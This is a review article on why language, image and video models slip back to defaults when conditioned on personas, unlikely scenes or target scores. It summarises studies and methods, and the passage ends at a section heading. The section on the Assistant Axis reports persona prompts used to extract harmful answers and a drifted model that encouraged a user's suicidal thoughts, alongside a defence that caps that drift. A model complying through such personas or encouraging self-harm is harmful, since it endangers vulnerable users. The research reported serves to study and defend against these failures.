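In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) found that models were 9.7 percentage points less steerable towards incongruous personas than towards congruous ones. They call a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely among real people, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending.

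The researchers took opinions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and paired each one with a group that often holds it and a group that seldom does. Seven models then wrote statements that a member of the group who held that opinion would agree with. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the opinion in the prompt or the opposite one. The table shows how often the statements supported the opinion in the prompt.

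| Topic | Opinion alone | With a group that often holds it | With a group that seldom holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The opinions are the same in every column, so the models could express most of them when the prompt named no group. In politics, adding a label that clashed with the opinion lowered the score by almost 16 points. Because the prompt stated the opinion outright, a statement against it is a wrong prediction of what the person would say, as well as a failure to follow the prompt. People whose opinions clash with their political label aren't rare. Liu and colleagues calculate that 44.5% of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

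The models in this study include GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama 2, so current ones may do better. GPT-3.5 handled clashing gender personas as well as ordinary ones, but its score on political personas fell from 100% for ordinary ones to 83.5% for clashing ones. A model's default opinion was a poor guide to where it would fail, since models were easier to steer towards their default side only 51.5% of the time, hardly better than chance.

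### Personas that become too similar

A model can follow each persona fairly well and still make the personas too similar to one another. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight post-trained models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. The models filled in a standard personality questionnaire as each persona, and the researchers compared their answers with those of 2,058 Americans.

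To measure coverage, they drew a region around each real person's answers, reaching as far as that person's nearest neighbours, and counted the share of regions that contained at least one simulated person. The best model, Qwen3-4B, reached 80%, and five of the eight models fell between 38% and 64%. Raising the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely increased coverage, so sample size doesn't explain the shortfall.

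Training a model for role-play made this worse. Llama 3.1 8B had a coverage of 47%, while a version fine-tuned on literary characters had 16% and chose the middle option for 83.7% of its answers. Yet the fine-tuned version used the widest range of answers of any model when judging moral dilemmas. Anyone who wants a varied simulated population therefore has to check its variety on the task at hand.

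Models that followed the personas most closely also exaggerated them. Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait, and Qwen3-32B's answers ranked the personas almost perfectly by these levels. But its high and low groups differed by an average of 13.7 within-group standard deviations. That is more than three times the difference between the top and bottom thirds of people on a normally distributed trait, which is about 4.1 on the same measure. Xiao and colleagues instead compared the model's result with typical differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between groups of people, which is too harsh because ordinary groups, such as men and women, aren't selected for the trait.

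Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that describing a persona in more detail can make models follow it less reliably. They started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision-making style and background. In one 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance between the personas' internal representations shrank from 14.38 to 5.90. This is only indirect evidence about behaviour, but less detail also gave better results in a second test. When the models predicted how people respond to marketing, they were 61.8% accurate with age and gender alone, compared with 50.7% with customer profiles written by experts.

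These profiles differ from the simple personas in content as well as length, so the test doesn't prove that length was the cause. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that models kept to some combinations of attributes much better than to others of the same size. It is safer to add an attribute only after checking that it changes the answers in the right direction.

Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, tried to correct the problem by training small additions to three open models without changing the original networks. Their method represents a persona by both its exact words and a numerical summary of their meaning. Training on simulated dialogue then moves the model's internal state towards the answers the real person gave and away from the other options. Average accuracy in predicting survey respondents' answers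 rose from 27–29% to 38–41%.

The training only partly fixes the problem, and some of the gain may have little to do with personas. Before the training, all three models scored exactly 13.8% on the political questions, which suggests they were all choosing the same options almost regardless of the persona. On religion, the Llama model's accuracy fell slightly after the training. The averages also combine typical and untypical opinions, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the incongruous cases.

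### What post-training does to steerability

Liu and colleagues found that post-training on human preferences made models more steerable than post-training on example answers alone (90.3% against 81.1%), though it also made their statements less varied. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, compared post-trained models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families with their base models.

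In the tests, a model was given a description and some examples, such as one person's answers to earlier survey questions, and had to predict the next answer. The post-trained version was significantly less accurate than its base model in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in seven. Two of those seven concerned which chatbot replies a person prefers, which is close to what post-training teaches.

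Sorensen and colleagues ran the same comparison on tests of general ability, where examples in the prompt mainly show the model what kind of task it faces. The post-trained models did better in eight of 24 comparisons and worse in two. So they could still use examples to recognise a task, but they were worse at using examples to move away from their own expectations, an ability the researchers call in-context steerability.

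The two studies seem to conflict because they gave models different tasks. Liu's prompts stated the opinion, which gave an advantage to models that follow instructions well, and all the models in that study were post-trained. In the newer tests, the model usually had to infer an unfamiliar person's views from a few answers. A user with a post-trained model is therefore better off stating an unusual opinion explicitly than relying on examples.

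Spectrum Tuning also proposes a remedy, a training method of the same name. It trains a base model on many collections of text, each with a description followed by several outputs from the same person or process in random order. Because many different outputs would fit, the model learns to spread its probability over them and to adjust as it sees more examples. The method mostly preserves the base model's steerability and adds a little. On five multiple-choice tests from sources outside the training data, the resulting models matched their base models' accuracy in ten of 15 comparisons, beat it in three and fell short in two.

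### Training a model towards one side

Comparing released models can't show which part of post-training causes the damage, because companies train for many things at once. Dierking and colleagues isolated one part, using about 3,000 everyday dilemmas built around six pairs of opposing values, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. They trained separate copies of a model towards each side and held back some of the questions for testing, including every question about work and family.

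Such training can cause two problems. The first is default collapse, where the model almost always takes one side when the prompt doesn't specify a perspective. The second is steerability loss, where instructions to take the other side stop working. A model could in principle have default collapse without steerability loss, just as a lawyer with firm opinions might still argue either side of a case.

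The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 over its twelve training runs. The last column comes from a repair the researchers tried afterwards. The model counted as following or recognising on a question only if it succeeded for both sides.

| Measure on new questions | Before training | After one-sided training | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
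| Follows an instruction to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which answer fits either side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

After only 48 training steps, the share of questions on which the model would follow either instruction had dropped from 88% to 27%. The results were almost the same for work and family, which the training had not covered, so the model had learned to favour a value and not just a set of answers. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 showed the same pattern.

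To repair the collapsed models, Dierking and colleagues trained them only on recognition questions. The models regained the ability to follow either side while mostly keeping their default. The recognition and steering prompts had very similar wording, so practice on one may have carried over directly to the other. The recovery therefore doesn't establish that the models had failed because they could no longer recognize what the instruction required.

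A second experiment, using survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree, also weakens that explanation. Before any training, Llama 3.1 could answer 46% of these questions as either group on request, but it could identify which answer belonged to which group on only 13%. So on many questions the model followed the instruction without passing the recognition test. One-sided training lowered the 46% to 31%, and recognition training raised it to 66%.

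The near-total loss in the table also depends on the multiple-choice format. The same models also wrote answers in their own words, which an AI judge scored from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full agreement with the requested side and 4 meant balance. When the models were told to take the untrained side, their average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12. Models that almost never picked the untrained option could therefore still lean towards it in prose. The repair raised the average over both sides to 6.63, although about 13% of the repaired models' free-text answers were malformed.

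### How a small reward gap grows

The training in the table simply used one side's answers as the correct ones. Reward training works differently. A second model scores each answer, and the training favours answers with high scores while penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, the ideal result is

trained probability of y = base probability of y × exp(βr(x, y)) / Z.

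Here β sets the balance between the reward and the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Reward training thus reweights the answers the base model already gives.

Z cancels out in the ratio of two answers' probabilities. If one answer gets Δ more reward than the other, training multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(βΔ). With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 50, the factor is e⁵, or about 148. A model that was evenly split between the answers now picks the better-rewarded one 99.3% of the time. Even if the base model had favoured the other answer by 10 to 1, the trained model would favour the better-rewarded one by almost 15 to 1.

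This fits the belief-dynamics formula of Bigelow and colleagues, in which a prompt has to overcome the log prior odds. Reward training shifts those odds by βΔ, here 5 nats. If each example in a prompt supplies 0.7 nats, as in the earlier invented case, a user needs about seven more examples to get back to the base model's odds.

In the experiments, stronger rewards produced more default collapse. Llama 3.1 took the trained side on 52% of new questions with β at 5, on 69% at 20 and on 90% at 50. Only substantial disagreement among the people supplying the preferences limited this effect. When a quarter of the preferences favoured the other side, the model still took the trained side on 93% of questions at the strongest setting, about the same as with unanimous preferences. With a 55 to 45 split, the figure was 70%.

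The formula explains the default but not the loss of steerability. It gives the best response to each training prompt on its own, and none of them included an instruction to argue for the other side. The loss must therefore come from how the network generalises, since the same weights produce all its answers. In free text, the size of the loss didn't match the strength of the reward. All the models became less steerable during training, but the ones with the weakest reward settings ended up among the least steerable.

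Developers could also change the training objective. Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty for straying from a chosen mix of perspectives. In their analysis, this changes how often each perspective appears, but not which answers reward training favours within each perspective. If ordinary reward training would give odds of 148 to 1 for one perspective over another, the chosen mix is even, and the two are weighted equally, the odds fall to the square root of 148, or about 12 to 1. First trials on two pairs of values moved the mix towards the target, but they don't yet show whether the method preserves steerability.

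### Drift away from the default

In the cases so far, a model slips from a requested persona back toward its default. A model can also drift out of its default Assistant character during a conversation. Researchers call both persona drift, although the two need opposite remedies.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure distance from the Assistant persona inside the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

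1. Have the model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as lawyer, oracle or ghost.
2. Average the model's internal state over its answers in each role, which gives one vector per role.
3. Do the same for answers in its normal manner.
4. Subtract the average role vector from the normal one. The result is a direction in the model's internal space, the Assistant Axis.
5. For any new answer, measure how far its internal state lies along this direction.

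To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the models along it. Pushing them away from the Assistant made them adopt other personas more readily. For example, Qwen, told to act as an economist, stopped describing itself as a language model and gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Pushing further often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

They then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the Assistant when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the simulated user was in emotional distress or wanted to discuss the AI's own nature. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position but hardly predicted the change from the previous answer. This suggests that the models were responding to the latest message more than drifting steadily away from the Assistant.

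This drift can be dangerous. In one simulated conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. The further a model was from the Assistant in one answer, the more often it complied with a harmful request in the next. The correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52) and depended on the role. For example, the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

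To restrain the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position τ on the axis and correct the internal state h whenever it falls below:

h ← h − v × min(position of h − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the correction adds 2v and brings the position back to 5. If the position is already 6, nothing changes. The researchers put τ at about the average position of normal Assistant answers and applied the correction in several layers. On prompts that use a persona to extract harmful answers, it reduced such answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. They picked the best of many settings on these same tests, so the result on new ones could be somewhat worse.

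These harmful prompts work because the model follows the persona too well. Without the correction, they drew harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. A limit that keeps the model near the Assistant would presumably also weaken harmless personas that the user wants, such as a novelist's villain.

### Long coding sessions

Conversations with coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their own, can last for thousands of steps. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 57 such sessions donated by programmers. At various points, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy, so the questions couldn't affect the session. When asked for its favourite programming language, a Claude model answered that it had no preferences after meaningless filler text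 of the same length as the session, but chose Python after the real session.

An AI judge scored how closely each answer matched the usual Assistant manner, from 0 to 3. In a comparison of 23 models using one real session of 9,643 steps, 17 models scored at least 0.30 higher or lower after the session than after filler. The change usually appeared early and then stayed about the same. Compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, didn't reset it. Real sessions on unrelated tasks had a similar effect, so the session's content mattered little.

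Most of the 23 models were continuing a transcript that Claude had written, and they may have been imitating its manner. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the judge. Over all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average difference of 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 5, but some other judges found a difference in the opposite direction. The models' ranking was more stable than the size of the effect. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 changed the most, by 1.20 points, while GPT-6 hardly changed.

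These results seem to conflict with the finding that coding keeps a model close to the Assistant, perhaps because the studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues measured the model's internal state while it answered coding questions, in much shorter conversations. The coding-agent study examined answers to personal questions after the task had been set aside. A model may well remain a dependable programmer while becoming more talkative about its tastes.

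A single reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models back close to the top score. It stated that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and included an example answer that was just a command. Since many of the test questions ask about preferences, the reminder nearly gives away the answer that the judge rewards. On other tasks with strict output formats, inserting an exchange with the same structure but no mention of the persona worked just as well. Ding and colleagues conclude that the reminder acts as a general reset.

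The effect on format matters more to users in practice. When told to output one command and nothing else, Claude models added extra text more often after the long session, and models from several other companies wrote much longer answers. Repeating the format instruction just before the request is an easy precaution.

### When the persona's instruction disappears

A persona can also vanish because the software stops sending it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and exchanged messages with its user on Discord. In February 2026, after a series of automatic status checks, the agent began to refer to Paul as someone else and claimed it had no direct access to Discord.

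He first guessed that the repeated checks had gradually displaced the persona. But when he replayed the incident with the persona in the system prompt throughout, the agent never failed in 46 attempts. The actual cause was the surrounding software, which sent the persona's description when a session started but left it out when the session resumed. The conversation history was still there, so the model could read everything Paul had written.

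Fraile Navarro then tested this fault experimentally. The agent failed in some way in 37 of 40 sessions without the description, compared with none of 20 with it. One status check had as much effect as 15. But when a conversation with a person that often referred to the persona replaced the status checks, the agent never rejected the persona in 20 sessions. In all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro restored the description, the agent became Paul again.

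An agent that returns to normal conversation may still not have recovered its persona. About a third of the affected agents did return to normal conversation after the user objected. Fraile Navarro then asked, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one of 18 such agents answered as Paul, while all 17 agents that still had the description did. These counts use a scoring scheme he revised after seeing ambiguous answers, but the original scheme gave nearly the same result (none of 18 against 15 of 17).

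This was reversion to the default, but it is weak evidence of how hard the default is to override. When the persona's description disappeared, the system prompt still contained the general instructions of Claude Code, the coding software that ran the agent. A model that calls itself Claude under those instructions is arguably following the condition it has. The study covers only one model and one persona, but developers can easily check for the same fault by logging what the software sends at each turn and by asking the agent who it is instead of relying on its tone.

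Even when the description stays in place, a persona can fade. In Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, four models played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Two of them were GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The team ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns and had AI judges rate the student's symptoms every four turns on a clinical questionnaire. They compared three kinds of intervention with doing nothing:

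- Sending the whole persona again reduced the drift by 35% to 38%.
- A two-sentence reminder to stay in character reduced it by 22% to 27%.
- Instructions that a second AI model wrote to correct specific behaviours reduced it by 87%.

Intervening only after signs of drift worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule, so a user without monitoring can resend the persona every few turns. The third method looks far better, but its advantage is probably inflated because the model that wrote the instructions had access to the judges' ratings on each questionnaire item, and those same ratings measured the outcome. The instructions could therefore be tailored to the symptoms being rated, and the simulated student's other behaviour may have improved less.

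## Generating images and videos of unlikely scenes

Image and video generators also tend to fall back on common scenes when prompted for unlikely ones. When a prompt asks for a snowy beach with waves, Mochi, an open text-to-video model, tends to produce a tropical beach. Users often respond by raising the guidance scale, a setting that makes the output depend more strongly on the prompt. Whether this works depends on the model and on which part of the prompt the output left out.

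### What the guidance scale does

Many of these generators are diffusion models. Developers add random noise to a picture and train a network to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each of many steps. The early steps determine the layout and the later ones add detail. A video model removes noise from all the frames of a clip together.

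Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual way of strengthening a condition. They left the condition out of some training examples at random, so that one network learned to predict the noise both with and without it. At each step of generation, the program makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt).

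Here w is the guidance scale, and at w = 1 the prompt has its ordinary effect. Context-aware decoding uses the same formula with w = 1 + λ. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improved individual pictures but reduced their variety.

The scale multiplies the difference between the two predictions, so it changes the size of the prompt's push but not its direction. Suppose that at some step the words "a snowy beach" push the picture 2 units towards palm trees and 1 unit towards snow. Doubling the scale changes these to 4 and 2. The push towards snow may now be strong enough for snow to appear, but it is still half the push towards palm trees. If the words "no vehicles" push a picture towards vehicles, doubling the scale doubles that push too.

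### Pictures of worlds with different rules

Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, tested 14 image generators on a benchmark called CF-World. It has 1,092 scenarios based on school-level physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology, each with three prompts. A set might look like this (the example is invented):

- **Factual.** An apple comes loose from its branch.
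- **Explicit counterfactual.** Gravity pulls upwards, so an apple that comes loose from its branch rises into the sky.
- **Implicit counterfactual.** Gravity pulls upwards. An apple comes loose from its branch.

Two AI models, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro, scored the pictures from 0 to 1, based mostly on whether the main subject followed the rule. The table gives Qwen3-VL's scores, which agreed slightly better with human ratings than Gemini's did.

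| Model | Factual | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Seedream 5.0 (ByteDance) | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| FLUX.2-dev (open) | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| BAGEL (open) | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| BAGEL with reasoning (open) | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Average of 4 commercial models | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Average of 10 open models | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

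Most of the drop occurs between the first two columns, even though the explicit prompt describes the outcome. Language models in the earlier data-to-text test could nearly always repeat a false statement from their input, but an image generator has to draw it, which seems much harder. Making the model work out the outcome itself adds only about 0.12 to the drop.

The scoring somewhat exaggerates the first drop, because if a model's factual picture scored below 0.5, Lei and colleagues set both of its counterfactual scores for that scenario to zero. This lowers the counterfactual averages, especially for weak models, but cannot explain the whole gap.

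The researchers then looked for the cause with three smaller tests on the ten open models. One used simple symbols to test 33 rules in their real and altered forms, for example with gravity pointing left. The models averaged 0.38 on the real rules and 0.33 on the altered ones. Since they were bad at applying both, a bias toward the familiar versions explains little of the failure. Another test asked for pairs of things that rarely appear together. The average fell from 0.97 for common pairs to 0.85 for rare ones.

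In the third test, Lei and colleagues replaced the name of the key object or attribute in the explicit counterfactual prompts with a description. If the name itself triggers the usual picture, removing it should help. Every model improved, but only by 0.01 to 0.09. They conclude that names have some influence but are not the main cause. The gains may also come partly from the extra detail in the descriptions, because the test did not make the same change to the factual prompts.

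Researchers who test whether models can interpret unusual pictures must first make them, and how often they reject the results shows which changes are hard to generate. Wang and colleagues used Gemini to edit ordinary pictures, then had two people label each result without knowing what it was supposed to show. They kept a picture only if both people chose the intended answer and approved its quality.

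| What the edit changed | Candidates | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Number of an animal's legs | 302 | 36.4% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 208 | 38.5% |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 50.6% |
| Colour of an animal | 135 | 88.9% |
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 90.2% |

At these rates, it takes almost three attempts to get one usable picture with a changed number of legs. The difference may arise because adding a leg or turning an object upside down changes its structure, while recolouring an animal does not. Some pictures were rejected because they were blurred or ambiguous, not because the model reverted to the usual form, and no acceptance rate for unaltered pictures is available for comparison.

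Building an unusual scene in stages can help. *Replace in Translation* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a common scene and replaces one part at a time. To get a cat astronaut riding a horse on the moon, the system draws a man riding a horse on grassland, changes the grassland to the moon, and then the man to the cat. After each replacement, it checks that everything required so far is present and goes back a step if something is missing. The final pictures contained 91% of the requested objects when the prompt named two, but 45% when it named five.

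### A failed video shows a simpler prompt

Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures*, investigated why a larger scale corrects some videos and not others. They used 400 prompts of each of three types:

- **Rare scenes** combine things that seldom occur together, such as snow and a beach with waves.
- **Negations** exclude something, as in "a highway at sunset with no vehicles".
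- **Late events** have to happen partway through the clip. In one prompt, a wave washes a tall sandcastle completely flat.

For the sandcastle prompt, Mochi produced a convincing beach and castle but no wave. Kang and Zwicker propose that a failed video is a good video of a simpler prompt, which they call the default prompt. They construct it by removing the difficult part of the request, which leaves "a tall sandcastle standing on a beach", or by replacing a rare element with a common one, which changes the snowy beach to "a tropical beach with waves".

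To check this, the researchers generated videos directly from 24 default prompts. The sandcastle video showed the same scene as the failed one. An AI judge found the expected default scene in all eight videos for late events and in six of the eight for rare scenes. The check was inconclusive for negations because a video of "a highway at sunset" may have no vehicles by chance.

The default prompt also makes it possible to measure how strongly the model reacts to the difficult part. Kang and Zwicker call this measure demand:

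demand = size of (prediction with full prompt − prediction with default prompt) / size of (prediction with full prompt − prediction without prompt).

The program makes all three predictions from the same noisy video and averages the ratio over the first quarter of the steps. Suppose the prediction with the full sandcastle prompt differs by 10 units from the prediction with no prompt, and by 6 units from the prediction with the default prompt. Demand is then 0.6. A demand close to 0 would mean that mentioning the wave hardly changes the prediction, and a demand close to 1 would mean that it changes the prediction about as much as the whole prompt does. Demand measures the size of the change, but not whether the change goes towards what the user wants.

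Calculating demand takes about a quarter of the compute needed to generate one video. The early steps are enough because whether the model will follow the prompt seems to be determined while it forms the layout. Demand depends little on the seed, the number that fixes the starting noise.

The demand measure is more useful for choosing a remedy than for predicting failure. On two of the three video models tested, predictors based on a prompt's wording, such as its length and how rare a language model rated the scene, did no better than chance at identifying which rare scenes would fail. Adding demand improved the predictions for all three models, but only slightly.

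### Three results from the same change

Kang and Zwicker doubled Mochi's guidance scale from 4.5 to 9 and had AI judges classify every video as a success or a failure. The prompts came from collections designed to cause failures, so ordinary prompts would fail less often.

| | Rare scenes | Negations | Late events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures at the usual scale | 47.2% | 36.5% | 49.5% |
| Failures at the doubled scale | 29.7% | 40.7% | 52.7% |
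| Failed videos repaired by the doubled scale | 54.0% | 17.1% | 32.8% |
| Failed videos repaired by a new seed alone | 32.5% | 25.0% | 27.9% |

The last row is needed to interpret the one above it, because each video at the doubled scale also had a new seed, and some would have succeeded without the change of scale. For negations, doubling the scale fixed fewer failures than generating again at the original scale. For late events, it fixed about a third of the failures but ruined 38.6% of the videos that had been successful.

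The researchers later repeated the experiment on 160 prompts of each type, using the same seed at both scales. Negations and late events again showed no clear change, and rare scenes improved much less than before. The larger scale fixed 60 of 480 videos but made 31 others fail, which lowered the failure rate from 34.6% to about 28.5%. The benefit therefore seems real, but the 17.5-point fall in the main experiment may overstate it. Scales of 6.4 and 12.7 gave the same overall pattern, and colours became more saturated as the scale rose.

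Kang and Zwicker use demand to explain the three results. Failed rare scenes and late events had lower demand than successful ones, so the model was hardly reacting to the difficult part. A larger scale can amplify a weak reaction until snow appears on the beach, but it can't make the wave arrive late because it applies equally to every frame. Failed negations had higher demand than successful ones, and Kang and Zwicker infer that the model reacts strongly to "no vehicles", but by shifting its output toward vehicles.

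The explanation for negations is the least certain. Demand does not measure direction. If guidance were pushing the video towards vehicles, larger guidance scales should have caused more failures, but the repeated experiments found no such increase at any scale. The correlations between demand and failure are also weak, at most 0.18 in absolute value on Mochi.

A second model, CogVideoX, gave almost the opposite results. Raising its scale from 7 to 12 increased failures on rare scenes from 51.8% to 71.8% but reduced failures on negations from 38.8% to 25.5%. About a third of the newly failed rare scenes were blank or abstract frames, so the larger scale had partly broken the model. Most of the others were coherent videos, and many showed the common version of the scene.

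These results also count against the explanation for negations. On CogVideoX, too, the negations that failed had higher demand, but increasing the guidance scale helped. High demand therefore does not mean the model is reacting in the wrong direction. The researchers could not run the same test on the third model, HunyuanVideo, because its training builds the guidance into the network, leaving no ordinary scale to adjust.

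### Steering away from the common version

If a larger push in the same direction does not work, a program can change the direction. *DCR* (Kang and Zwicker, 2026), an earlier paper on rare scenes, does this with a method called default completion repulsion, which subtracts the pull toward the common version of the scene.

1. A language model rewrites the prompt with the rare element replaced by its most common counterpart, so "a snowy beach" becomes "a tropical beach".
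2. At each step, the program calculates the ordinary guidance push u and a second push v towards the common version, using a lower scale for v.
3. It takes the difference d = v − u, which points from the requested scene towards the common one.
4. If u points partly along d, the program removes some or all of that part:

new push = u − s × d × max(d·u, 0) / ‖d‖².

The dot product d·u measures how much d and u point the same way, and ‖d‖ is the length of d. The strength s is zero for the first fifth of the steps so that the layout can form. It then rises to 1, and the correction switches off for the last fifth.

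In the invented snowy-beach example, u was 2 units towards palm trees and 1 towards snow. Let v be 4 towards palm trees and 0 towards snow. Then d is (2, −1), d·u is 3 and ‖d‖² is 5. At full strength, the program subtracts 0.6 × d from u, which leaves 0.8 towards palm trees and 1.6 towards snow. The push towards snow is now the larger one, and changing the scale could not have achieved this.

On Mochi, DCR reduced failures on the 400 rare scenes from 47% to 31% without lowering visual quality scores. Failures fell most, from 72% to 18%, for conflicting materials and states, such as a melting ice sculpture in a snowy field. They fell from 58% to 40% for objects with unusual properties, such as a glowing clay pot, but only from 46% to 40% for unusual times of day, such as a rainbow at night.

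Of the remaining failures examined, 29% occurred because DCR removed content that both versions of the scene needed. In 25% the correction was too weak, and in 24% it did almost nothing. In another 12%, the video reverted to a common version that the rewritten prompt did not cover. All these results rely on an AI judge from the same model family as the model that rewrote the prompts, and the researchers have not yet checked them against human ratings.

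Negations need a different correction. *NEGATE* (Kang and Lin, 2026) runs the model on the forbidden phrase alone, such as "vehicles", to find the direction that leads to it. The method then caps how far the guidance can push in that direction and subtracts only the excess. If the guidance pushes 1 unit towards vehicles and 3 towards a sunset, and the two directions are independent, a cap of zero removes the push towards vehicles and leaves the push towards the sunset at 3. The cap starts loose and tightens in later steps.

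An ordinary negative prompt, which many image programs offer, is cruder. It replaces "no prompt" in the guidance formula with the unwanted content, so the program pushes away from that content at every step, even when this is unnecessary. When Kang and Zwicker used the common version of a rare scene as a negative prompt, the videos often came out nearly black, because the program also suppressed what the two versions shared.

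*TPD* (2026) describes a correction for events that should happen late in a video, which treats early and late frames differently. Even with the correction, the late event was missing from 32% of videos. The method worked least well when something intact, such as a sandcastle, had to be destroyed. It only reweights the model's own predictions, so it cannot produce an event to which the model assigns almost no probability.

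In the guidance-scale study, Kang and Zwicker applied all three corrections to all three types of prompt on Mochi. The table shows the percentage of videos that failed.

| Method | Rare scenes | Negations | Late events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 36.5% | 49.5% |
| Doubled scale | 29.7% | 40.7% | 52.7% |
| DCR | 29.5% | 36.5% | 45.3% |
| NEGATE | 32.8% | 23.0% | 50.2% |
| TPD | 32.5% | 35.7% | 32.3% |

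All three corrections helped with rare scenes, but only NEGATE clearly helped with negations, and only TPD clearly helped with late events. Kang helped develop all three, and each set of prompts comes from the paper that introduced the matching correction. Each correction's results on its own paper's prompts may therefore somewhat overstate how well it works. The results on the other prompts are more informative because the researchers had no reason to design the correction for them.

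### What to try after a failed video

Demand is most useful for choosing between DCR and a larger scale. Among the rare scenes that failed on Mochi, the larger scale fixed about a quarter of those with the lowest demand and about two thirds of those with the highest. Kang and Zwicker set the threshold at a demand of 0.59. The larger scale fixed 64.9% of failures above that threshold and 38.5% below it.

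DCR repaired slightly more failures above the line (70.3%), but it also spoiled 27.6% of the videos that had been successful, compared with 13.2% for the larger scale. Below the line, DCR was better even after counting the videos it spoiled. This leads to the following rule for Mochi:

1. If the prompt excludes something, leave the scale alone and use NEGATE.
2. If something has to happen at a particular time in the clip, leave the scale alone and use TPD.
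3. Otherwise, calculate demand. If it is at least 0.59, raise the scale. If it is lower, use DCR.
4. If that fails too, try a new seed or another model.

The order of the steps matters more than the exact threshold, which has a 95% interval of 0.49 to 1.14. The researchers chose the threshold using the same prompts on which they measured the repair rates, so the difference in those rates may be smaller on new prompts. Seventeen of the rare scenes remained wrong under all four methods, but 12 of those succeeded on at least one of the other two models without any correction.

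On any other model, the user should first compare the two scales on a sample of each type of prompt, because the rule would have failed on CogVideoX. Many commercial services expose neither the scale nor the model's predictions, so their users can only generate again or reword the prompt. Judging by the CF-World scores, describing what should be visible, such as an apple rising into the sky, probably works better than stating only the rule that would cause it.

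## Asking for results better than any in the training data

A condition can also be a score. If a model learns from recorded games and their scores, a user can ask it to play a game that ends in a high score, perhaps higher than any in the records. Researchers call this return conditioning. It is a convenient test case because anyone can let the model play and compare its score with the one requested.

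### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, turned the idea into a simple method for learning from a fixed set of recorded games. At each step of a record, they noted the return, meaning the total reward from that step to the end of the game. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learned to predict each action from the return, the state of the game and the preceding steps. To play a new game:

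1. The user sets a target return, such as 100 points.
2. The model predicts an action from the target and the current state.
3. The program carries out the action and subtracts any reward from the target. If the action earned 10 points, the new target is 90.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the game ends.

Chen and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer on four Atari games, with scores scaled so that random play gets 0 and a professional gamer gets 100. It scored 267.5 on Breakout, 106.1 on Pong, 15.4 on Qbert and 2.5 on Seaquest. A leading conventional method did much better on Qbert (104.2) but about as well or worse on the others. On nine simulated robot tasks, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and the conventional method 63.9.

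In some Atari games, including Seaquest, the model could also exceed the best score in its data when given a higher target. But its Seaquest score was close to that of random play, so the best Seaquest score in its data was probably low.

In another task, conditioning greatly improved results by picking out good behaviour that was already in the data. The player has to pick up a key that opens a door two rooms later. Random play succeeded 3.1% of the time, while a conditioned model trained on 10,000 random attempts succeeded 94.6% of the time. About 300 of those attempts must have been successes, and a model that imitated only the successful ones did about as well (95.1%).

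### Scores that never occurred

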